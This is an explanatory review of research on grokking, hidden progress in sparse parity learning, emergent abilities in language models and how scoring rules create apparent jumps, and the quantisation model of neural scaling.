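Barak, Edelman and colleagues found hidden progress in a task where the network had nothing to memorise (*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*). Each input is a random string of n entries, each −1 or 1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to discover which k entries matter. It sees new examples at every step, so the training loss and test loss measure the same thing.

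With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of entries. Twenty random examples are usually enough data to rule out all the wrong ones. Finding the right set is still hard because a guess with two of the three entries right has no more correlation with the label than a guess with none right, so a learner gets no signal that it is getting closer.

Many kinds of network nevertheless learned the task, including two-layer networks, single neurons with unusual activation functions and, less reliably, transformers. For n up to 30 and k up to 4, their training time was roughly n^O(k), meaning n raised to a power proportional to k. This is near the theoretical minimum for a broad class of learning algorithms that includes noisy gradient descent. In most of the networks, error stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then fell rapidly.

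It would be natural to suppose that SGD wanders at random until it stumbles on the right set. Several findings count against this:

- A blind search through parameter settings should take a time exponential in n, whatever the value of k. The actual times depended strongly on k.
- Blind search sometimes gets lucky. If every try had the same chance of success, about one run in fifteen would finish within a tenth of the median time. Across a large number of runs, none finished far ahead of the median.
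- Runs that shared their initial weights but saw different examples took similar times. The initial weights largely determined how long learning took, which random wandering during training would not explain.
- A wider network should speed up a blind search by making more guesses at once, but beyond a certain width the training time stopped improving.

Barak and colleagues trace the progress to a signal in the first gradient. For one ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1 and which is trained to make its output correlate with the label, the gradient for input i depends on the average of label × xᵢ × M. Here M is 1 if most inputs are positive and 0 otherwise. If i is one of the k relevant inputs, xᵢ cancels out of the label, so label × xᵢ is a product of k − 1 inputs. Otherwise it is a product of k + 1 inputs. M correlates more strongly with the shorter product, and the difference in strength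 is called the Fourier gap.

For n = 5 and k = 2, the average is exactly 3/16 for each of the two relevant inputs and −1/16 for each of the other three. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 therefore raises the relevant weights from 1 to about 1.019 and lowers the others to about 0.994. This step does not yet improve the network's answers, but it begins to separate the relevant inputs from the rest.

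The gap shrinks like n^(−(k−1)/2) as n grows. Random error in an average over B examples shrinks like 1/√B, so a single gradient needs around n^(k−1) examples to reveal the gap, or about 130,000 for n = 51 and k = 4, ignoring constant factors. With small batches, the noise is larger than the signal at every step, but in the experiments the signal accumulated. The proof for ordinary two-layer networks requires large batches and a special choice of initial weights, so the evidence for small batches is experimental.

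A simplified network shows how steady growth can stay invisible for so long. It divides the inputs into k groups, each containing one relevant input, takes a weighted sum of each group, and multiplies the sums. If all weights start at 1, gradient flow does not change the irrelevant weights and increases each relevant weight w at the rate dw/dt = w^(k−1), the growth law of a chain of small weights. With k = 4, a relevant weight reaches w after a fraction 1 − 1/w² of the training time. The error depends on the size of w relative to the combined noise from the other inputs in its group. The approximate values for groups of 100 inputs are as follows.

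| Relevant weight | Share of training time passed | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 49.97% |
| 4.9 | 96% | 49% |
| 10 | 99% | 39% |
| 20 | 99.75% | 8% |

By the time the error reaches 49 per cent, the relevant weight has grown almost fivefold, and a plot of the weights shows this growth. Barak and colleagues also measure progress in ordinary networks by how far the weights have moved from their starting values. Unlike restricted and excluded loss, this measure can be calculated without knowing the final solution. When the researchers limited the number of examples and reused them, the same task produced grokking.

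In wide two-layer networks whose activation function raises its input to the power k, the error appeared to fall steadily from the start, without a plateau. Whether a plateau occurs therefore depends on the network as well as the task.

### Logarithmic axes and poor training setups

The plot that made grokking famous has a logarithmic time axis. Steps 100,000 to 1,000,000 make up 90 per cent of the run but fill only a sixth of the width of a logarithmic axis starting at step 1. Quintin Pope, a critic of the grokking literature, measured the plot and found that the rise in test accuracy takes up about 80 to 95 per cent of the training steps, depending on where one places its start and end.

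This observation concerns one run, which had no weight decay. Pope accepts that grokking can be rapid with explicit regularisation. In the run that Nanda and colleagues analysed, the clean-up phase lasted 4,600 of the first 14,000 steps, about a third, and test loss fell most steeply over an even shorter period.

More broadly, Pope thinks grokking is largely an artefact of poor training setups. A poor setup can lead the network to memorise the training data first, with weak regularisation eventually making it generalise. With a better setup, the network would generalise from the start.

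In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) plotted loss against the overall size of a network's weights. The training loss was typically L-shaped, low for any size above some minimum, while the test loss was U-shaped, low only over a middle range. A network whose weights start too large can therefore fit its training data before it generalises, which happens only once weight decay has shrunk the weights into that range. By changing the training conditions, they produced grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic tasks.

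Even a linear model can grok. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the correct answer is x₁, and x₂ is zero in every training example, so the training loss does not depend on w₂. If w₁ starts at 0 and approaches 1 like 1 − e^(−t), its error falls to 1 per cent by t = 4.6. If w₂ starts at 10 and changes only through weight decay of strength 0.001, it does not shrink to 0.1 until t = 4,605. The model can therefore do poorly on test inputs with nonzero x₂ for up to a thousand times as long as it took to fit its training data. If w₂ starts at zero, there is no delay. No new mechanism forms in this model, and its test loss falls smoothly throughout.

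Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that this sequence occurs in linear regression with more parameters than examples, trained by gradient descent with weight decay. They derive bounds on the delay and show that training settings can lengthen or remove it. In their experiments, the delay in nonlinear networks followed the same bounds.

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) reports that settings matter more than the type of network. Manir and Rupa trained networks on 20 per cent of the pairs in addition modulo 97. A four-layer network with GELU, a smooth activation function, grokked in all five runs under one combination of width, learning rate and weight decay, and in none of five under another. With suitable settings for each, the average delay was 50,800 steps for transformers and 45,600 for ordinary layered networks.

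Test accuracy on one of their plateaus was well above chance. In their example run it was 19.9 per cent, which they describe as "near chance", but guessing among 97 answers would give about 1 per cent. That network adds its representations of the two numbers before doing anything else, so it always gives the same answer to a + b and b + a. A network that has memorised 20 per cent of the pairs will therefore get about 20 per cent of the remaining pairs right. This partial generalisation comes from the architecture, not from learning the rule for addition.

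### The case for a real threshold

Pope's argument explains the delay better than the steepness. Several physicists and computer scientists think that grokking involves a phase transition, like the freezing of water. A steep curve isn't enough to establish this. Zhao asks for a rise that narrows as the system grows and for an order parameter, a quantity that is small in one regime and large in the other. The order parameter should preferably be something other than test accuracy, since test accuracy is what needs explaining.

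In the simplified parity network, the rise in accuracy takes up a smaller share of training time as the groups of inputs get larger. With groups of 100 inputs, nearly all the improvement in error comes in the last 4 per cent of training. With groups of 10,000, it comes in the last 0.04 per cent. The threshold in performance is real in this case, but the relevant weights still grow smoothly, making progress towards it that accuracy does not show.

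Other theories allow for a threshold without hidden progress. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) analyses how an attention head comes to copy earlier tokens. It illustrates the kind of transition involved with a polynomial, which for one choice of constants is

S(m) = (r/2)m² − m⁴ + m⁶/2.

Here m is the order parameter, which can stand for the strength of copying, and r is a setting such as the amount of data or noise. The best solution is the value of m with the lowest S. This value is 0 when r is slightly above 1 and close to 1 (or −1, by symmetry) when r is slightly below 1. It jumps without passing through the values in between, so tracking m does not reveal that the switch is coming.

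That result describes the best solution at each setting, not the path of a training run. At r = 1 a barrier of height 0.07 separates the two solutions, and m = 0 remains a local minimum until r falls to zero. Gradient descent that starts at m = 0 would stay there long after a better solution exists, unless noise carried it over the barrier. The same distinction matters for the grokking theory of Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, in which memorising and general minima compete. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports that their analysis also found hysteresis, in which the solution a system occupies depends on the direction from which it reached the current setting. Hysteresis is a mark of this kind of transition that a steep but ordinary curve would not produce.

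*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) tests whether grokking is a phase transition by varying system size and tracking a property of the network's internal representations rather than its accuracy. The results reject a smooth crossover. The paper treats the type of transition as a separate question, and notes a rival account in which grokking is a slow relaxation, as in glass, with no phase transition.

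These findings are consistent with the gradual changes that Nanda and colleagues measured. A transition that is sharper in larger networks can still take thousands of steps in a small one, which is long enough for a progress measure to detect it. But the theory of attention heads shows that a smooth progress measure need not exist for every jump, so finding one for modular addition doesn't guarantee that one exists for other tasks.

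### Model size and the race to memorise

Larger networks both memorise and generalise faster. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured both speeds to find out when memorisation is faster. They trained two-layer transformers of many widths on half the table for division modulo a prime p. The generalising time is the number of passes through the training data a model needs to reach 99 per cent accuracy on the other half. To measure the memorising time, they replaced the answers with random ones, which a model can only memorise, and recorded when it reached 99 per cent accuracy on those.

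In Song and Ye's experiments, grokking occurred consistently, in all ten runs with different random seeds, only in models larger than storing the training data required. This began near the size at which the memorising time fell below the generalising time. Song and Ye estimated that their models could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. For p = 113, the training half of the table holds about 43,000 bits, enough to fill a model with 55,000 parameters. Some models larger than this still generalised without delay.

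Across ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988. But the predictions were consistently too high, and grokking typically started at a size about 32 per cent below the predicted size. This offset changed with the training settings, so the method needs recalibrating for each setup. The generalising time is also an imperfect measure, because a model may be memorising during the same period.

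Model size changes the outcome because it affects memorising time and generalising time differently. In their fitted formulas, memorising time scales as e^(15.5f), where f is the fraction of the model's capacity that the data would fill, and generalising time scales as the number of parameters to the power −1.11. If the data fill 40 per cent of a model's capacity, doubling the model's size cuts the memorising time by a factor of 22 but the generalising time by a factor of only 2.2. If the data fill 10 per cent, doubling the size cuts both by a factor of about 2.2, and further increases reduce the generalising time more than the memorising time.

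Larger primes give larger tables, which take longer to memorise. The formulas, fitted to primes up to 139, imply that for primes above about 168 (95 per cent interval 149 to 193), memorising is not the faster process at any model size, so no model should grok consistently. Song and Ye then tested larger primes and found five cases of consistent grokking above 168, but none at 193, 197 or 199. The formulas correctly predicted that consistent grokking would stop, though they located the limit only approximately.

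### Grokking in language-model pretraining

Language models are usually trained on most of their text only once, so they have less opportunity to memorise it than a network trained on 3,830 pairs thousands of times. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that grokking is an edge case with little practical importance. They note that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed, and that studies which produced it in images or ordinary text had greatly increased the initial weights. They cite Pope's concern that results from simple tasks may not carry over. They still consider grokking useful for testing general theories of learning and for showing where better progress measures are needed.

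Two later studies looked for something similar during pretraining, when a language model learns to predict text. Neither could use the original definition, because pretraining has no small set of labelled examples for the model to fit perfectly.

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tracks models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on five grammatical phenomena from BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence of a pair. It divides the test items by the model's exposure to related material in its training text, using the more familiar group as a stand-in for training data and the less familiar group as a stand-in for new data. Accuracy consistently became high on the more familiar group first. The delay is real, but the training text may have contained other sentences that follow the same grammatical rule, and less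 familiar wording could be harder for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied ten copies of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMoE, saved at even intervals during training. They counted a training passage as memorised once the model's loss on it became low and stayed close to its final value. They tested generalisation with questions on mathematics, code, common sense and specialised knowledge, after lightly training each copy to follow instructions. The model's performance began to improve steadily only after it had memorised a certain number of passages, and that number was higher for mathematics and code than for the other two areas.

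They call the pattern local grokking, because different groups of data went through it at different times. To show it, they grouped passages by when the model memorised them and questions by when its answers became consistently correct, then matched the groups by similarity of content. Each matched pair shows a flat training loss followed by a jump in test accuracy. Part of that jump comes from the grouping. If a group contains only questions that the model answers correctly from the sixth copy onwards but not at the fifth, accuracy on that group must rise from 0 to 100 per cent between those copies. The delay between memorising a passage and answering the matched questions is more informative, although it depends on how well the matching works.

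"Memorised" also has a weaker meaning here than in modular arithmetic. Li and colleagues point out that the loss on a passage may become low before the model has trained on it. In that case the model can't have stored the passage, and the low loss is already a form of generalisation.

Li and colleagues also offer progress measures for a large model, OLMoE. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input through a few of the many subnetworks, or experts, in each layer. They recorded these routes for passages whose loss was already low and stable. The routes of different passages continued to become more alike, and each passage's route became more consistent from one layer to the next. In the final layer, however, the routes grew more varied.

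Both measures tracked test performance closely. Accuracy's correlation with the difference in routes was between −0.93 and −0.98 in the four areas, while its correlation with training loss ranged from −0.07 to 0.79. But the analysis compared at most ten copies of one model, all from after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, and any two quantities that change steadily over the same few points will be strongly correlated. Li and colleagues have evidence that the routes change alongside generalisation, but not that the change in routes causes it. Nanda and colleagues had more direct evidence, because performance collapsed when they deleted the frequencies.

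## How a scoring rule can turn steady improvement into a jump

The best-known claims of sudden improvement in language models are about emergent abilities, which appear as models get larger rather than during a single training run. Much of the debate over these abilities is about how to score answers.

### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples of abilities that, they argued, nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. One was arithmetic with two-digit and three-digit numbers, which is part of BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on these problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57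 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

Such thresholds can mislead people about what a method can do. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, performed at chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without the architectural change they had proposed.

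Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, report the scores for one of these curves. On three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1 per cent, one with 13 billion scored 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion scored 80 per cent.

### From digits to whole answers

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule can produce a curve like this from steady improvement. They start from the smooth fall of test loss with model size. Suppose that a model with N parameters has an average loss per token of

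ℓ(N) = (c/N)^a,

where c and a are positive constants. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. So p = e^(−ℓ), which also changes smoothly with size.

Now suppose the researcher uses exact match, which marks an answer of L tokens as right only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a right answer is p^L. The researcher could instead use token edit distance, the number of tokens that need changing. This is about L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. If each digit is one token, the two rules give these results.

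| Chance that each digit is right | Five-digit answer right | Twenty-digit answer right | Average wrong digits out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8% | 0.004% | 2 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.2% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 0.05 |

Raising p, the accuracy on each digit, from 0.6 to 0.8 halves the number of wrong digits but increases the exact-match score on twenty-digit answers only from near zero to about 1%. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 increases that score by about 70 percentage points.

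The same arithmetic in reverse gives estimates of digit accuracy from the three-digit addition scores. If every answer had three digits and errors were independent, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent would correspond to digit accuracies of 22, 43 and 93 per cent. The exact-match score rose by about 6 points per doubling of model size between the first two models and by about 19 between the last two. Estimated digit accuracy rose by 19 points per doubling and then by 13, so the apparent acceleration disappears.

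However, the formula alone does not produce a jump. With a = 0.5, model size must increase 480-fold for the exact-match score to climb from 10 to 90 per cent, whatever the length of the answer. Longer answers only shift the climb to larger models, 25 times larger for five digits than for one, and 400 times larger for twenty. On the usual logarithmic axis, the climb looks sudden only if much of it falls in a gap between the models tested. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could query had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest two differ in size by a factor of 26, which in this example is enough to take a score from 13 to 67 per cent with no model in between.

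Schaeffer and colleagues list three causes of apparent jumps: the scoring rule, this sparse sampling of large models, and too few test questions. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right has a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. A model that gets one in ten thousand right will almost certainly score zero as well, so the test is unlikely to show the tenfold improvement between them.

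Multiple-choice tests usually give 1 point if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. With two options, a rise in the correct option's probability from 0.45 to 0.55 takes the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, a squared error, only falls from 0.30 to 0.20. But a benchmark score is an average over many questions, so it jumps only if the correct option becomes the most probable on many of them at about the same model size.

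### When errors are not independent

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent, but defend the assumption on the grounds that the resulting curves resemble the published ones. The argument depends heavily on how far the errors are from being independent.

A model that gets 90 per cent of digits right in five-digit answers will get 59 per cent of answers fully right if its errors are independent. That figure rises to 90 per cent if one answer in ten has every digit wrong and the rest have no errors, and falls to 50 per cent if no answer has more than one error.

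When errors cluster completely, exact match and digit accuracy are equal, so a jump in one is also a jump in the other, and the scoring rule cannot explain it. Errors could cluster this way if a model either has learned a method for adding numbers or hasn't, because using the method would correct all the digits together.

Digits can also differ in difficulty, as they do in long multiplication. Suppose a model gets four digits right 99 per cent of the time and the fifth only 20 per cent of the time. Its average digit accuracy is 83 per cent, which under the simple formula would mean 40 per cent of answers right, but the true figure is 19 per cent. If a slightly larger model also gets the fifth digit right 99 per cent of the time, exact match rises to 95 per cent, while average digit accuracy rises from 83 to 99. The model's accuracy on one digit really did change abruptly, and partial credit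 makes that change look smaller. To tell these cases apart, researchers need the accuracy of each digit, not just the average.

### Tests on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and image models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model's exact-match score was above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

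Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, raise two objections to Schaeffer and colleagues' argument. The first is that if the right answer is 9724 and a model gives 2724, token edit distance counts only one error, although the answer is off by 7,000. The second is that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the results from the larger test set on a logarithmic vertical axis, where a rise from 10 to nearly 100 per cent looks modest. The first objection is a good reason not to treat digit accuracy as skill at arithmetic, but it leaves open whether the outputs improved smoothly. The second is stronger, because the extra questions showed that small models were improving from a very low base but did not remove the steep rise in the share of correct answers.

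Schaeffer and colleagues examined which BIG-Bench scoring rules went with reported jumps. Jumps appeared under at most five of the 39 preferred rules for the benchmark's tasks. In a separate, hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, more than 92 per cent appeared under two rules, exact match and the multiple-choice grade. BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, so these two rules are unlikely to dominate merely because others were rarely used.

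The count of five depends on a strict cut-off. According to Berti and colleagues, a jump counted only if the gap between the best and worst scores was more than 100 times the typical step from one model to the next. Scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would give a ratio of only 8.5. The hand-compiled list did not use this cut-off, but its examples still fell under only four of the 39 rules.

BIG-Bench also makes it easy to find jumps by chance, because at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations to search. Using LaMDA's public outputs, Schaeffer and colleagues applied the Brier score to tasks that had shown a jump under the multiple-choice grade. The jumps disappeared, although Berti and colleagues count only three such tasks.

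The last set of tests worked in the opposite direction, creating jumps in image models that had none:

- Small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, had a reconstruction error that fell smoothly with size. When the score became the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off, it rose sharply.
- Convolutional networks classified handwritten digits with steadily increasing accuracy. When a network earned credit only for getting a whole group of digits right, a jump appeared.
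- Transformers that classified handwritten characters from many alphabets behaved in the same way when the score required every character in a sequence to be right.

These experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump, but they don't prove that one caused any particular jump in a language model. In an article by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer attributed the appearance of emergence entirely to the choice of metric. The paper claims only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it allows that language models may have others that are real.

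Wei and colleagues had already suggested that exact match might disguise gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were still close to chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because jumps also occur in classification tasks, which don't require long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues can reply that classification is also scored with a threshold. Wei and colleagues' other objection is harder to answer. When a problem takes several steps, all-or-nothing marking of the final answer does not explain why the quality of the intermediate steps rises above chance when it does.

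Berti and colleagues cite several tasks, including translation from French to English, where performance jumps under measures that give partial credit. The translation task was scored with BLEU, which compares short runs of words in a translation with those in a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU is also a sharp measure. In its basic form, it gives zero to a translation that shares no run of four words with the reference, however many single words are right. In their simulations, the score fell steeply when the error rate per token rose from 5 to 10 per cent. A jump in BLEU is therefore weak evidence against their explanation.

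### Thresholds in the pretraining loss

A better test is to look for a jump under a measure with no pass mark. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) did this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, and they plotted performance against average pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested copies saved during training. They also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each. All the models had the same architecture and used text from the same collection.

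Models with the same pretraining loss scored about the same on 12 tests, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

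Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The turning point remained in both. The Brier score did improve somewhat before the loss reached 2.2, but only towards the value that a model gets by guessing evenly. With four options, giving each a probability of 0.25 yields a Brier score of

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

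A model that puts all its confidence in one option at random has an average Brier score of 1.5. It can halve that to 0.75 by spreading its confidence evenly across the options, without learning anything about the answers. Du and colleagues' models did not beat 0.75 until their loss passed the threshold. A small model's Brier score can therefore improve smoothly without the model getting better at the task, which weakens the LaMDA result unless those models were already doing better than even guessing.

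Schaeffer and colleagues describe emergent abilities as sharp and unpredictable. Du and colleagues' results support "unpredictable" more than "sharp". Their curves bend at the threshold and then climb gradually, but someone who had tested only models with a loss above 2.2 would have seen no sign of improvement to extrapolate.

The format of the tests does not seem to explain the flat stretch. RACE, a reading test, also uses multiple-choice questions with worked examples in the prompt, and performance on it improved from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that the four late tests are simply harder. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2025) offers another possible explanation for flat stretches in general. Wu and Lo sorted questions by difficulty and found that, as models grew, performance on easy questions at first rose while performance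 on hard ones fell. The two trends cancelled out, so the average stayed flat. This could happen under a continuous score too.

Du and colleagues' evidence has other limits. They applied continuous measures only to the two exams and scored the mathematics problems by exact match, so Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation could still account for the thresholds on those problems. The figure of 2.2 also depends on their text and how they divided it into tokens, so it does not carry over to models trained on other text.

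Berti and colleagues cite further evidence from Gu and colleagues (2025), who trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. How well the models learned the biographical facts changed abruptly at a certain model size and at a certain proportion of biographies in the mixture. Both transitions appeared in the loss on held-out text, a measure with no pass mark. Berti and colleagues also describe experiments in which runs that differed only in their random seed split into good and poor performers under a continuous score.

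### Thousands of models on a leaderboard

Most of the original examples of jumps came from a few well-known model families. Sun and Wang (2025), whose study Berti and colleagues summarise, looked for jumps across many more models. They used two sets of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. One set covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks, and the other covered 4,569 models on six harder ones. The benchmarks included MMLU and GSM8K, two of the tests on which Du and colleagues found a threshold.

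None of the twelve had a sharp transition. The fitted curves of performance against size were continuous, and many were U-shaped or wavy. Gains became unpredictable above about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and about 84 billion on the harder ones. Performance declined beyond that point on three of the harder benchmarks.

This is good evidence that, across models in general, size alone does not determine when an ability appears. It is much weaker evidence of what happens when one developer makes the same kind of model larger. Suppose every model family jumps from 0 to 80 per cent at its own threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters. The average score over all families will be 0 at 1 billion, 40 per cent at 10 billion and 80 per cent at 100 billion. These averages form a straight line on a logarithmic axis,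 although no family improved gradually.

Thresholds vary between model families. GPT-3 and LaMDA improved at arithmetic at different sizes, and Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not. Du and colleagues note that Meta's LLaMA-13B can outperform the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, and attribute this to more training tokens and better-filtered data. Models on a leaderboard differ in all these ways, and many have had further training for particular uses.

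Sun and Wang's statistical model allowed for differences between architectures, but adjusting for each architecture's overall performance would not line up thresholds that occur at different sizes. The method also fits smooth curves, which tend to make a sudden jump look gradual.

A controlled series holds the data, architecture and training method fixed and varies only the size. Du and colleagues' smaller models come close, but they also differed in the number of training tokens, and all of them stayed near chance on the four late tests. To find out whether increasing size alone produces a jump, researchers would need a controlled series with closely spaced sizes on both sides of the threshold, several runs at each size and a continuous score. For someone choosing among existing models by size, the leaderboard's smooth curves are more relevant evidence.

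## How many small jumps add up to a smooth curve

If each model family improves abruptly at a different size, their average performance can still rise in a straight line. The same could happen inside a single model. Its test loss is an average over every skill the test text requires, from spelling to arithmetic, and the model might learn each skill suddenly at a different time.

### The quantisation model

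*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that networks acquire knowledge in separate pieces, called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, a grammatical rule or a method for adding numbers. The paper assumes that a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and acquires the most useful quanta first. A larger network, or one trained for longer, therefore acquires more quanta in the same order. The paper also assumes that the frequencies with which different quanta are needed to predict text follow a power law.

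Number the skills from the most to the least frequent, and suppose that each test example calls for exactly one of them. The share of examples that call for skill k is

pₖ = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1),

where a larger α makes the frequencies fall faster. The divisor ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, so the shares add up to 1. If learning a skill lowers the loss on its examples from b to a, the average loss after n skills is

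L = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …).

The sum in brackets is the unlearned share. Approximating it with an integral gives n^(−α)/(αζ(α+1)), so the excess loss, L − a, falls as a power of n. With α = 1, the frequencies are 0.608/k².

| Skills learned | Frequency of the latest skill | Unlearned share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.006% | 0.6% |

The first skill removes 61 per cent of the excess loss in one step, but the hundredth removes only about 1 per cent of what is left, so a plot of the loss starts with visible steps and soon looks like a smooth curve.

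The steps would be much smaller in real language models. Michaud and colleagues measured a power law in model size across the Pythia family, with an exponent of 0.083. If α has that value, only about one token in 22,000 requires the thousandth skill, and learning that skill removes less than a ten-thousandth of the remaining excess loss.

The model also predicts how the loss depends on parameters and data. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a network can learn is proportional to its size, and the excess loss falls as a power of model size with the same exponent α. If a network needs 100 examples of a skill to learn it, then with α = 1 the tenth skill requires about 16,000 training examples and the hundredth about 1.6 million. Cutting the excess loss by a factor of ten therefore takes ten times as many parameters but a hundred times as much data.

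### Parity tasks and language

To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues combined 500 sparse parity tasks in one dataset. Each task was to compute the parity of a different set of three bits out of 100, and extra input bits identified the task. Task frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different tasks, while the average loss fell smoothly. Because the researchers had built separate skills into the data, this result does not show whether natural text has the same structure.

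The pattern was less clear in language models. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens for Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, excluding parameters that store the vocabulary. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several. They suggest that these tokens depend on several quanta, and call them polygenic, like traits that depend on many genes. This explanation makes the hypothesis consistent with the results but harder to test, because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve.

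Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, built a polygenic task with known parts. The answer was 0 if two parities were both 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that can compute only one of the parities can determine the answer when that parity is 0, which is half the time, and does no better than chance in the other half. Its loss should therefore level off at half a bit. In the experiment, the loss levelled off near there, then fell again when the network learned the other parity. In a separate test with 64 single-parity tasks, the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the median fall for one task.

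Michaud and colleagues also searched for quanta in the smallest Pythia model. They grouped 10,000 tokens by the direction of the loss gradient, assuming that tokens with similar gradients use the same internal parts of the model. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a numerical sequence. Group size fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, compared with the theory's prediction of −1.08. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so this agreement only weakly supports the theory.

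They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete, and accept that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends their model and suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel rather than one at a time.

### A proof for networks trained by SGD

The quantisation model takes the jumps as given. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, prove that SGD produces them in a two-layer network. The target is a sum of P terms,

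f(x) = a₁σ(v₁·x) + a₂σ(v₂·x) + … + a_P σ(v_P·x).

Each term responds to the input along its own direction v, and the number a sets its strength. To learn a term, the network has to turn one of its neurons towards that direction.

Let u be the squared overlap between the neuron's direction and the right one, so that u is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they coincide. When σ is a particular fourth-degree polynomial, u at first grows according to

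du/dt = 8au², which gives u(t) = 1/(1/u₀ − 8at).

In d dimensions, a random direction starts with a u of around 1/d. If u₀ = 0.001 and a = 1, the formula gives an infinite u at t = 125. Halfway to that time, u is only 0.002. It reaches 0.01 after 90 per cent of the time and 0.1 after 99 per cent. The neuron contributes very little to the output until its direction is nearly right, so the loss hardly changes before the end.

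In the theorem, each term has its own learning time. Slightly before that time, u is still below 1/√d, and slightly after it, u is close to 1. The interval between these two points becomes a smaller fraction of the learning time as d grows. Zhao requires a real threshold to narrow in this way as the system gets larger.

If the strengths fall as p^(−β), with β above ½, term p takes a time proportional to p^β to learn and lowers the loss by an amount proportional to p^(−2β), ignoring logarithmic factors. Adding up the drops still to come at time t gives a loss proportional to t^(−(2β−1)/β), until the network runs out of neurons. With β = 1, the drops have the same relative sizes as the skills in the table above and occur at times proportional to 1, 2, 3 and so on. About 5.8 per cent of the loss is left at ten times the first learning time, and about 0.6 per cent at a hundred times the first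 learning time.

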